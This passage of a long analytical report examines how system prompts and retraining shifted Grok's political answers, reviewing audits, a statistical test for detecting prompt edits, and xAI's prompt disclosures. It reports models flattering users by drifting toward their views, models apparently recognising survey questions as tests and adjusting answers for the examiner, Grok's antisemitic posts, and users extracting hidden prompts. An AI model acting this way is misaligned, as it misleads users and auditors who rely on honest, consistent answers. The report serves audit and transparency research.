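He wrote two sets of 2,700 prompts about immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI and three wars. One set used templates, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", filled in with a phrase about the subject. For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete messages modeled on real chat logs. A third of each set was meant to be neutral, and the rest took a side. Three models from other companies then scored every response from 1 (entirely on one side) to 5 (entirely on the other), with 3 as neutral, and he used the majority score. The *lean* is the average score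 minus 3, so it runs from −2 to +2.

On the neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's average distance from the center was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with the generated messages. The differences were largest on climate change and the war in Ukraine. When neutral prompts asked for information about climate change, the model's lean toward urgent action was 1.63 with templates and 0.39 with generated messages, a difference of almost a third of the scale. Chalkidis attributes this to the phrase that filled the template's blank. The model seems to have treated "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" as a claim that the problem is severe, although the phrase sounds neutral. He reports similar patterns for Grok 4.3.

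Loaded wording has less effect on the Times's comparisons because the reporters used the same 41 questions for every prompt date. A loaded phrase would tilt the answers for every date in the same direction, so subtracting one date from another removes most of the tilt. The analysis is therefore more reliable on the direction of change than on where Grok stood on a given day. Some tilt could remain if a new prompt changed how Grok responds to loaded wording. For example, an instruction to doubt media viewpoints might make Grok resist a loaded premise that it used to accept. Asking each question in several wordings would test for this.

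Chalkidis also warns that models may recognize survey questions as tests and adjust their answers to suit an examiner. His study shows that models recognize templated prompts more easily than people do, but he did not test whether recognizing them changes the answers.

Tests may disagree about Grok's overall position partly because their formats differ. In *Washington Post* tests of June 2026, the models answered in 30 words and a reporter judged which side's arguments appeared. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of answers, only right-leaning ones in 33 percent and both in 27 percent, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns, placed Grok slightly to the right, at −7.8 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The other seven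 models fell on the liberal side.

Grok's score in *PoliticsBench* is an average over 20 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8, nearly four times that of most other models. The 95 percent range for Grok's true average therefore runs from about −22 to +7, so the test can't establish that Grok leans right. The wide spread suggests that Grok took strong positions in both directions. If so, an average near the center describes few of its answers, which is another reason to prefer the Times's breakdown by subject over a single score.

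### A test that detects a change without judging it

Kröger and Barkett test only whether two sets of answers differ, which avoids the problem of scoring them. Their test comes from Levin and colleagues, who designed it to find out whether someone had copied a company's secret system prompt. It represents the average meaning of each set as a vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. For each question, the auditor then pools the old and new answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups, computing the similarity each time. The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is no higher than that of the original sets. If it is under 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

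If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and a random split of the answers should often look as different as the real one. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value as low as the real one, so 400 out of 1,000 gives 0.4, which is no evidence of a change, while 3 out of 1,000 gives 0.003. Splitting within each question prevents one group from getting most of the answers on religion and the other most of those on taxes, which would make the groups differ for that reason alone.

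For the Grok 4 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five general questions meant to bring out a worldview without asking for personal opinions. The test correctly classified all 50 pairs, 37 with an altered prompt and 13 without. The average p-value rounded to 0.000 for the altered pairs and was 0.615 for the unaltered ones.

The perfect score on 50 pairs is limited evidence because the 37 altered pairs all repeat one experiment, comparing xAI's published prompt with the same conservative Christian variant. Kröger and Barkett wrote that variant and tested it with questions about worldviews, which is close to the easiest case. The 13 unchanged pairs are too few to show whether false alarms are rare, since a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of unchanged pairs would make no errors on 13 of them about half the time. xAI's prompts of 6 and 11 July would make a harder and more realistic pair because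 the company wrote both for its own purposes.

The test can't distinguish a move to the right from an equal move to the left, because swapping the two sets of answers gives the same similarity. The p-value doesn't measure the size of a move either, because it shrinks as the auditor collects more answers. If the test had been run throughout July 2025, it might have flagged the edits before and after the leftward swing without showing that they moved Grok's answers in opposite directions. Kröger and Barkett suggest further analysis of how close the answers are to particular parties, but they think existing measures of that kind cost too much to run often.

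An auditor who runs the test often will also get false alarms. At a threshold of 5 percent, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of indicating a change when nothing has changed. Testing once a day would produce about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51 percent chance of at least one in the first two weeks. Testing ten subjects separately every day would produce about 180 a year. There were fewer than 18 known political edits to the reply bot's prompt in 2025, so most of the alarms from a daily test could well have been false.

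Lowering the threshold to 0.05 divided by 365, or about 0.00014, would reduce false alarms from a daily test to an average of one in 20 years. The auditor would need more than 7,300 random splits to measure a p-value that small, but this would take little extra work because splitting reuses answers already collected. The stricter test would miss more of the small real changes unless the auditor also gathered more answers each day.

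Repeating a flagged test with new answers would also work, since both tests would flag an unchanged prompt only once in 400 days. But the second test also needs new answers from the old prompt, which may be gone by then, so the auditor has to save a spare set in advance.

News can also trigger the test, because a bot that searches the web gives different answers as events change. Turning search off through the API would prevent these false alarms, but the auditor would then probably miss a prompt edit that excludes sources, as xAI's did in February 2025.

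## What prompts leave in place and what retraining changes

The prompts that the New York Times tested moved Grok to the right on some subjects and to the left on others. Two accounts of how a system prompt works are consistent with that result. Under *selection*, the model's weights already encode many ways of answering a political question, and a prompt changes which one the model uses. Under *replacement*, the position in a prompt can override the model's own on almost any subject.

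If a system prompt selects among outlooks the model learned in training, it should work well for outlooks that are common in the training text and poorly for those that are rare or that post-training discouraged. An instruction about one subject should also shift answers on other subjects toward views that usually accompany it, so a model told to distrust regulators might become stricter on crime. Because the user's messages also influence the model, the instruction should have less effect as a conversation gets longer, and a persistent user should be able to bring out a different outlook.

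If replacement is right, the model reasons from the instruction as a premise. Its answers on a new topic should follow from that premise even when few people hold the resulting combination of views. The assigned position should last because the software resends the prompt with every request, and users should find it about as hard to change as a trained one. The same prompt should also produce similar positions in different models.

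On ordinary political questions, it is hard to tell from a model's answers whether a position was selected from those it had already learned or newly installed, because a model trained on much of the internet has already been exposed to every mainstream position many times.

### Twelve personas on seven models

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured how far a system prompt could shift the political answers of seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, covering four outlooks (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths. Each persona replaced the model's usual system prompt and told the model what it believed ("You believe..."). Each model answered a 70-item political questionnaire ten times under every persona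 and ten times with none, choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for each item. They scored each of the 910 completed questionnaires (63,700 answers in total) from 0 to 100 on several scales.

The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variance in scores (how widely they spread around their average) on economic questions and 93 percent on social ones. Consistent differences between models accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 percent. Another 8 and 5 percent came from models responding differently to the same persona.

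These shares depend on what the experiment varied. Personas that run from revolutionary socialist to hardline free-marketeer are bound to spread the scores widely, and Bućan and colleagues concede that the high figure is partly "by construction". They also describe an audit by other researchers in which the model accounted for over 90 percent, because that audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. The 88 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much prompts matter in general. The model's tiny share is more informative, because it would have been larger if some models had refused or kept the same positions across personas.

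The shifts were large. On a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the seven models averaged about 56 without a persona and about 6 under the strongest authoritarian one, and all seven crossed the midpoint. Grok 4.3 moved the fifth most overall, so by this measure it was not unusually easy to shift. The length of the personas alone doesn't explain these shifts. When the researchers gave DeepSeek's model a neutral persona as long as the strongest partisan ones, its answers moved about 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the partisan personas.

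### Where the persona reached its limits

Several of the detailed results fit the idea that prompts select among a model's existing political positions better than the idea that they replace them. The most radical left-wing persona, which called all wealth structural theft, moved five of the seven models, including Grok, less far left on economics than the next strongest version did. A model reasoning from the more extreme premise should have moved at least as far left. Hedging doesn't explain the result, because the models chose the neutral label for only 2 percent of answers under that persona, compared with 38 percent with no persona. The cause could be a limit set in training, but it could also be the questionnaire or an overwrought persona that worked badly as an instruction.

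In a follow-up, the researchers asked each model to combine a position on economics with one on government. Grok, GPT-5, Kimi and Qwen landed in all four requested quadrants, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed clustered near the middle, close to their positions without a persona. Every model except Grok came closer to the familiar pairings, left with libertarian and right with authoritarian, than to the opposite ones. Grok came about equally close to both, as replacement predicts, but when economics was paired with social questions, it favored the familiar combinations like the others.

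Those personas for economics and government didn't mention social questions. Even so, every model given the right-wing authoritarian persona scored between 20 and 39 on the social scale, which is on the traditional side, while every model scored above 60 with each of the other three. Instructions on two subjects had changed answers on a third, in the direction that selection predicts. The questionnaire may have contributed, because items written for one scale can also touch on another, and Bućan and colleagues can't separate the two influences.

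Personas that describe the user seem to have less effect on topics they don't mention. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT the profile of a Republican or a Democratic voter, through its memory or its custom instructions, and asked about topics the profile hadn't covered. Most of the suggestions overlapped, but the reasons and wording differed, and answers for Republican profiles included more about economic results. A profile of the user is a weaker instruction than "you believe", and the model may adapt its answers only to suit the user.

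The size of the shift also depended on its direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had seven models answer 62 political statements under 200,000 invented personas, and then added labels such as "right leaning authoritarian". According to Bućan and colleagues' summary, the models responded more strongly to that label than to its left-libertarian counterpart. They argue that this is because most models begin left of center and have further to move. Their own data on economics support this: the strongest right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average and the strongest left-wing one 38, but the left-wing one still brought them closer to its end of the scale.

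The argument fails on government. The models started at about 56, closer to the libertarian extreme than the authoritarian one, yet the libertarian persona finished about 15 points short of its extreme and the authoritarian persona about 6 points short of its own. Something in the weights, or in how the personas were written, made the models easier to move toward authority.

### Mild instructions and forced choices

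xAI's published lines of July 2025 were milder than any of these personas, because they didn't give Grok an ideology. The closest evidence on mild instructions comes from a comparison of how the models moved item by item. Bućan and colleagues recorded how far each of the 70 answers shifted for each model and correlated the patterns between pairs of models. Under the strongest personas the average correlations were between 0.66 and 0.81, where 1 means that two models shifted most on exactly the same items. Under the mildest they were between 0.34 and 0.46.

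If that trend extends to instructions like xAI's, their effect depends heavily on the model's weights, and a result from one model is a poor guide to another. This makes it harder to dismiss Ian Bicking's doubt that such a small edit could have done the same to a competitor's model. Tests with forceful personas can't show whether he is right, because a persona that reads like a manifesto overrides differences between models that a line about media bias might leave in place.

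The questionnaire format probably inflated the effect too. A model that must pick one of five labels can't qualify its answer or explain that it is playing a role. Only six refusals remained after a single retry. When the researchers explicitly allowed refusals, they got 5 in 420 answers, but they tested this only on DeepSeek's model. Picking "strongly agree" is also much easier than writing a persuasive defense of the position.

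*GermanPartiesQA* (2024), an older test, found that prompts had a weaker effect. It told models that they were a named leader of a German parliamentary group and asked them to agree, disagree or stay neutral on statements from a voting-advice service. The models adapted partly to the politician while keeping their base alignment. They were earlier models, including GPT-3.5, and a politician's name gives a model less information than 200 words of conviction. To play the part well, a model must also already know the party's platform, so the prompt can only select from positions the model has learned.

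### Conversations and pressure from users

Bućan and colleagues measured the political position a prompt gives a model at the start of a conversation, and say it is still an open question whether that position drifts as the conversation continues. Two studies of conversations without a political system prompt show the influences an operator's instruction would have to compete with.

Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations cover abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. The user reveals a view, asks the question, then presses twice for a straight answer without saying which answer they want. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each reply took a position and scored the position from 0 to 10.

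On pizza, all six systems moved toward the user's view, and Grok moved most. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers, even under pressure, while GPT-5.5 took one 93 percent of the time and leaned further toward legality the more liberal the user was. Every system condemned Nazism when talking to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. All of these models can therefore go along with a user, and something, probably post-training, limits this by topic. Grok 4.3's firm condemnation of Nazism is reassuring, but those conversations did not begin with anything like xAI's July instructions. The result also depends on a sensible correction. The judges had scored bare "Yes" answers to "was it evil or not?" inconsistently, so Timoneda counted them as full condemnation, which changed 75 of Grok's scores.

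DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but in the small talk beforehand, their replies moved closer to the user's view each time the user stated it. By the last statement, the user's identity affected the reply about three times as much as it had at the first.

Pressure sometimes worked in the other direction. When the user had revealed nothing, Grok's first answers on climate change averaged 9.6 out of 10, close to the scientific consensus. With strongly skeptical users they averaged 6.8, and between a fifth and a third of its answers to skeptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Each demand for a straight answer then moved Grok an average of 0.85 points back toward the consensus, which was nearer its trained answer.

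Grok was also the only system whose answers on a new topic followed the user's views on an earlier one. After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Among the answers that took a position, Grok replied with only "Yes" in 16 of 46 to strongly anti-abortion users and in none of the 119 to users who favored legal abortion. The overall trend disappears in the scores of one of the two judges, who scored "Yes" and "No" alike, but these counts don't depend on that scoring.

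*PoliticsBench* put models through role-plays in which deadlines and conflicting loyalties forced a decision. The models committed more strongly in the role-plays, scoring 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1 on direct questions. But their political lean moved by less than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the opening and final stages. Grok moved 8.4 points and was the only model to end further right than it began. Forcing a model to choose seems to reveal a lean more than it creates one, although the scenarios didn't argue for either side.

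The reply bot in July 2025 had a system prompt that encouraged provocative answers and a thread of strangers pushing it in one direction. None of these experiments combined the two, so the predictions about long conversations remain untested for the case that matters to an operator. A test could run one of the 12 personas through a hundred turns with a user who disagrees, and check whether the persona's effect on the answers fades.

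### Musk's turn to retraining

Musk had concluded by then that prompts weren't enough. In June 2025 he wrote on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to rewrite the body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. In July, days after the antisemitic posts, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt and found it surprisingly hard to avoid both "MechaHitler" and answers he considered "woke". He blamed the underlying model's training data and said the next model would train on a more selective set.

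Musk owned xAI and could change the prompt and see the results, so his account deserves some weight. But he had an interest in blaming text from the internet rather than xAI's choices, he published no measurements, and he spent only a few hours on the problem. His diagnosis, like his earlier remark that Grok was too compliant, does not fit easily with xAI's post-mortem.

Musk's difficulty isn't surprising in light of later experiments. A one-paragraph prompt can shift a model's politics a long way, but Musk needed a precise shift that made Grok somewhat less liberal on some subjects and left others unchanged. The personas that Bućan and colleagues tested did this badly. The strongest left-wing persona produced less left-wing answers than a weaker one, and instructions about economics and government also changed answers on social questions. Bućan and colleagues argue that an operator can shift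 a model's starting point through the prompt, but that changing the ceilings and refusals built into the model requires retraining or direct changes to its internal workings.

A developer can retrain a model without rewriting its corpus. Timoneda points out that it can repeat post-training for each release with new rules and new examples of preferred answers, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. A later Grok with different politics would therefore not be evidence that xAI carried out Musk's plan. xAI had already promised in 2023 to make Grok more neutral, after an early audit found that it leaned left.

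### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

Timoneda had saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026 and compared them with 250 from July 2026, in which Grok 4.3 received the same scripts. For each kind of user, the table shows how many of 150 answers took a position and the average score of those answers, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| User's stated view | Grok 3: positions taken | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: positions taken | Grok 4.3: average |
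|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 | 9.24 | 44 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 | 5.05 | 22 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | none | 10 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 | 1.90 | 50 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 2 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.83 |

Grok 3's answers roughly matched what each side wanted to hear, but most of them went to liberals. Grok 4.3 took a position with conservative users 74 times, compared with 22 for Grok 3, and no longer shifted toward legality for strongly liberal users. Its answers to moderate conservatives moved closer to the center, so it didn't become more restrictive with everyone, but Grok 3 had given that group only 20 answers.

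Among answers that took a position, the average score fell from 5.7 to 3.6, partly because of a change in who got an answer. An audit that scored every refusal as a neutral 5 would have found almost no change, since the overall average would have fallen only from 5.10 to 4.72.

Timoneda reached Grok through xAI's API and describes the input at each turn as the earlier messages and replies joined together. By that description, the input contained neither a political instruction from the researcher nor the prompts xAI publishes for its assistant and reply bot. If so, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights than any test on the live products. The isolation is still imperfect, because xAI could have changed hidden text or filters on its side of the API. Several releases also came between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them.

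Timoneda warns that the data show Grok's behavior changed "between releases, not why". Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions, though the direction matches what Musk has said he wants. The evidence is also weaker because the February conversations weren't part of the preregistered experiment and a single judge, GPT-5.5, scored both versions. Timoneda checked the judges against his own scores, but he used answers from an earlier GPT model that never argued for restricting abortion, so the check didn't cover a kind of answer Grok 4.3 often gave.

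A separate result also hints that Grok's trained values had shifted. Bućan and colleagues tested seven models without a persona, and only Grok 4.3 started right of center on economics, at 45.8 on a scale where 100 is furthest left. In 2025, the Times had found that Grok without xAI's prompt answered much like ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a shift because the questionnaires differ and 45.8 is only slightly off center.

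Even without a political prompt, the context of a question can affect a model's answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, asked six models to describe the person most likely to be asking them survey questions. Of the 353 descriptions, 94 percent were of a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and 91 percent cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. That fits Chalkidis's warning that models may recognize survey questions as tests and answer accordingly.

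### Old and new weights, old and new prompts

Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the weights requires testing all four combinations of old and new prompts and weights with the same questions. For Grok in 2025, the old weights are Grok 3 and the new weights are Grok 4 or a later version. The old prompt is the May version, and the new prompt is any of the July versions. The table shows the published results for each combination.

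| | Old prompt (May 2025) | New prompt (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights (Grok 3)** | The Times's 41 questions, if the reporters used Grok 3 | The same questions, on the same condition; also xAI's ablations, without published rates |
| **New weights (Grok 4 or later)** | Nothing, unless the reporters used Grok 4 throughout | The Times's questions, if the reporters used Grok 4 for the July dates |

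The summaries of the Times analysis don't identify which model the reporters tested. The reporters may have compared different prompts on the same model, but if they switched to Grok 4 for the July dates, both the prompt and the model changed.

Testing only the old weights with the old prompt and the new weights with the new prompt can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of retraining. Suppose, as an invented example, that Grok scores 40 on a left-right scale in the first test and 60 in the second. If the prompt alone caused the shift, the old weights would also score 60 under the new prompt. If they score 40 instead, the explanation depends on how the new weights score under the old prompt. A score of 60 would mean that retraining alone caused the shift, while a score of 40 would mean that the new prompt works only on a model retrained to respond to it. In that last case, the operator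 could undo the shift by restoring the old prompt, which would not work if retraining alone had caused it.

Statisticians call that last possibility an *interaction*, and there is reason to expect one here. Across the seven models that Bućan and colleagues studied, differences in how models responded to a persona accounted for three to seven times as much variance as consistent differences between the models. Those models came from different companies, and two versions of Grok may resemble each other more, but nobody has published the same estimate for Grok.

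The newer studies fall outside the four cells. Timoneda compares old and new weights, apparently without any xAI prompt. Bućan and colleagues vary the prompt on a single version of Grok, but none of their prompts is xAI's. Together, the studies make it likely that both the weights and the prompt can shift Grok's politics substantially. They can't show how much each contributed to the difference between Grok in early 2025 and Grok in 2026, or whether the July prompt lines would have the same effect on the retrained model.

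Nobody appears to have run xAI's July instructions on another company's model, so it is unclear how far the antisemitic posts were specific to Grok 3.

Outsiders can no longer fill the top row because, according to Timoneda, Grok 3 is unavailable for queries. xAI could still fill it if it kept the weights. Anyone with API access could fill the bottom row by running the May and July 2025 prompts on Grok 4.3 with the 41 questions from the Times. If the gap between the two sets of answers were about as large as in 2025, the prompt's effect would have survived several rounds of retraining. A much smaller gap would be harder to interpret, since the July lines might have less effect on the new weights, or the new model might already give the answers those lines once produced.

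## What publishing the prompts lets outsiders check

Researchers can rerun the prompts of May and July 2025 on a later version of Grok only because xAI published them. In a statement about Grok's South Africa replies, printed by VentureBeat, the company promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review "every prompt change" and comment on it. It also promised stricter review of edits and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers.

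Outsiders can check xAI's promise to publish its prompts by comparing the published files with Grok's behavior. They can't see whether xAI reviews edits or staffs a monitoring team, but the events of July 2025 are some evidence on both. The antisemitic posts followed a code update that restored old instructions, so the new checks either didn't cover the software around the prompt files or failed to catch those instructions. If the monitoring team existed by then, it didn't act quickly, because the bot kept running for hours after staff noticed the posts.

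### What xAI posted

The grok-prompts repository holds template files in Jinja, a language for text with blanks that software fills in and conditions that it applies. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a profile on a site that tracks open-source projects, lists separate prompts for the chat assistant, the reply bot, the button that explains a post, and the summaries of DeepSearch, a research feature. The license lets anyone copy and reuse the files, provided they share modified versions on the same terms.

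*Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* dates the first release to 16 May 2025. Its main chat file was named grok3_official0330_p1.j2. If "0330" means 30 March, the prompt was already weeks old when xAI released it, which makes it less likely that xAI wrote it with publication in mind.

The file contains every condition, so a reader can see all the text Grok might receive but not which text it received in a given conversation. Some of that text can be personal. In December 2024 Willison relayed a finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Almost no two users can have had the same prompt at that time.

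The subheading of *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quoted the words "extremely skeptical", while heise described the prompts as essentially technical instructions. That description fits most of the text, but one short sentence among the technical ones may have been enough to produce Grok's Holocaust reply. xAI deleted the instruction about South Africa before publishing any prompts, so the repository has no record of the edit that led xAI to create it.

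### What the files made easier to check

In February 2025, users learned about the instruction to ignore some sources only because Grok recited it. The July edit was much easier to establish because xAI was by then publishing the prompts. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* gave the time of the upload to the minute, and on 8 July Fortune (2025) compared the new lines about the media with the milder ones from May.

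Users also noticed deletions. When xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council noted this on Bluesky, adding that "other recent changes remain", according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. Two months later, the New York Times was able to send Grok its old prompts again because copies of them existed.

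The dates on GitHub don't reliably show when Grok began using a prompt. They record when xAI uploaded a file, and since the company did this by hand, Grok may have started using the text earlier or later. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune that the July change came on Monday, although the upload was on Sunday evening. Git, the software on which GitHub runs, also lets the author of a change choose its date, so outsiders have to trust whoever entered it unless someone else saw the file arrive. Willison, in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, describes having Anthropic's published prompts split into files with fake dates so that he could browse them as a history, and he said openly that the dates were fake.

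The public record also misled people about the cause of the July posts. Reichlin-Melnick suggested that the deleted line might have turned Grok into "Nazi 4Chan". Like Willison, he could choose only among the lines he could read, which didn't include the three that xAI later blamed. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* had mentioned in parentheses that the company might have made other changes that weren't public.

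### Instructions that never reached the repository

Willison concluded from the missing lines that xAI's manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job" and recommended that the repository update itself whenever a new prompt goes into service. Automatic updates would keep the files current, but they probably wouldn't have exposed the July instructions, because those came from code that appended text to the prompt, not from a new prompt file. For outsiders to see them, xAI would have had to publish the full text the model received.

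The repository also left out whole products. In August 2025, Grok's website exposed the prompts for its personas, characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* lists a romantic anime girl called Ani, a therapist, a doctor and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's prompt says "You are suspicious of everything and say extremely crazy things", and has the character spend its time reading the message board 4chan and watching Infowars videos. Another passage tells a persona to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

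People who choose a "crazy conspiracist" presumably know they are getting a performance, so this prompt is less deceptive than an instruction secretly placed before everyone's questions. But it shows how much further xAI would go in a prompt it hadn't published. It also ends with an instruction to "keep the human engaged" with follow-up questions. A month earlier, xAI had partly blamed the antisemitic posts on an instruction to keep replies engaging.

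### The report that Grok 4 Heavy hid its prompt

*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a report from 12 July 2025 suggesting that xAI had started to conceal a prompt on purpose. An anonymous subscriber asked to see the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that thinks for longer and comes with a $300-a-month plan. After 98 seconds, the model replied that it was unable to show it. The user asked whether explicit instructions forbade this, and the model answered yes.

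Jeremy Howard, who shared the report, contrasted it with a deleted February post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin. Babuschkin had written that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

The model's "yes" is weak evidence, because the question had already supplied the explanation. Willison soon added that Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags, which are markers in angle brackets that divide a text into parts, and that the website may have failed to display text containing them. He also reported that another user had asked Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores, and that after five minutes it printed a long prompt. A model instructed to keep its prompt secret would probably have refused that request too, so a display fault seems the more likely explanation.

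Willison's second update concerned the prompt that Heavy printed. Heavy can search, so it might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt online and repeated it. The printed text opened with "You are Grok, a curious AI built by xAI", whereas the regular prompt identified the model as Grok 4. This suggests that Heavy didn't copy the current Grok 4 prompt, but it could have found an older one or made some of the text up. As Willison says, outsiders can't tell, because Heavy shows so little of how it reaches an answer. Publishing prompts makes this problem worse, because a model that can search may recite the public file when someone asks for its real instructions.

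### The repository in 2026

In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page for the prompts gave 2 September as the date of its last update, although the company had since released a new model, Grok 4 Fast. Users couldn't tell from the files whether xAI had kept the old prompts or had stopped uploading new ones. xAI updated the files on 17 November, the day it announced Grok 4.1.

That month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, surveyed what AI companies disclose. Its *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its products. This is too generous, since the survey's own list of what xAI released doesn't include the personas. But the list has one valuable item, the text that xAI inserts ahead of API requests to Grok models. It confirms that, by late 2025 at least, the API was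 adding text to what developers sent.

As of 31 May 2026, SourcePulse listed the repository's last change as six months earlier, which is consistent with the November update. xAI had since moved on to Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. In April, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. xAI may have resumed publishing after 31 May.

| Instructions | In xAI's repository | Where else outsiders found them |
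|---|---|---|
| Assistant on Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Yes | Grok would recite them |
| Reply bot | Yes, but not the lines restored in July 2025 | xAI's post-mortem |
| Personas | Not among the listed contents | Grok's website, by accident |
| Text added to API requests | Yes, by November 2025 | None reported |
| Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 | Apparently not by 31 May 2026 | Copies that users extracted |

Users have filled part of the gap by getting the newer models to recite their instructions. Beam's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* profiles a collection of these instructions, which included those of a test version of Grok 4.3 by May 2026. The collection had about 40,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, compared with 4,135 for xAI's own repository.

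One extracted prompt shows how outdated xAI's official files had become. According to *Grok 4.2*, the model leads a team with three other agents, called Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, and writes the final answer for the team. If each agent has its own instructions, an outsider would need all four prompts to know what shaped an answer. The extracted copy gives the leader's role, and xAI's repository predates the arrangement, according to SourcePulse's dates. Without an official version, outsiders cannot check such copies for errors.

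Letting the public comment on each change also seems to have had little effect. In October 2025 the repository had 71 open reports and proposed edits from users, and SourcePulse later rated its maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". xAI may have read the comments without answering, but users could not tell.

### Anthropic published its prompts first

Anthropic published its system prompts more than eight months before xAI did, although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called xAI's release the first by a frontier AI company. Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) recorded on 26 August 2024 that Anthropic had published the prompts for three Claude models, all dated 12 July, and promised to keep them up to date. Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell had already posted a Claude 3 prompt on X in March 2024, as The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some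 of Claude's secret sauce* (2024) notes. xAI may still have been the first large company to publish the prompt for a bot that replies to strangers in public.

Anthropic's disclosure has limits too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* (2024) quotes an announcement that the log covers the Claude website and mobile apps, and that these prompts don't affect the API. The Future of Life Institute, citing Willison, notes that the published text omits the descriptions of the model's tools. At its most open, xAI published both tool descriptions and the text it adds to API requests, while OpenAI published neither. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 gave the date in reply to a two-word question sent through the API, even when he supplied his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text.

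The larger difference is that Anthropic kept publishing its prompts. By November 2025, it had posted three versions each of the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it was logging edits between model releases. In August 2026, Willison could still read the current prompt, for Claude Opus 5, including an instruction about a dispute involving Anthropic. In June, the company had suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls. Under the instruction, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked, give a fair account without offering opinions, and point users to Anthropic's statement for more.

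Like xAI's February 2025 line about Musk and misinformation, this instruction tells a company's chatbot how to discuss a subject in which the company has an interest. Anthropic asks its chatbot for accurate facts but also has it refer people to the company's own account of events. Readers can see that instruction and object to it, whereas users had to get xAI's line out of Grok themselves.

### What governments accept as disclosure

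On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after the antisemitic posts, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors may show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

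A vendor can therefore comply by handing over test results instead of its prompt. On a literal reading of the order, disclosure can also excuse a slant, so an instruction like xAI's line on media bias would be less of a problem for a vendor if users could readily see it. The order calls for documents but not for proof that a disclosed prompt is the one in use.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies buy technology, followed with guidance in December 2025. The guidance calls for at least general documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and model cards, and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies may also request more detail, including system prompts, but the public may not see what they receive.

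The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to disclose more than their system prompts. As quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 7.1 has them provide the system prompt and also describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. xAI signed the chapter that contains this measure. However, companies give this information to the EU's AI Office in a report, not to the public, and the measure refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. xAI could meet that wording by providing the Grok assistant's prompt and leaving out the reply bot's prompt, which caused most of the trouble in 2025.

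### What proof would require

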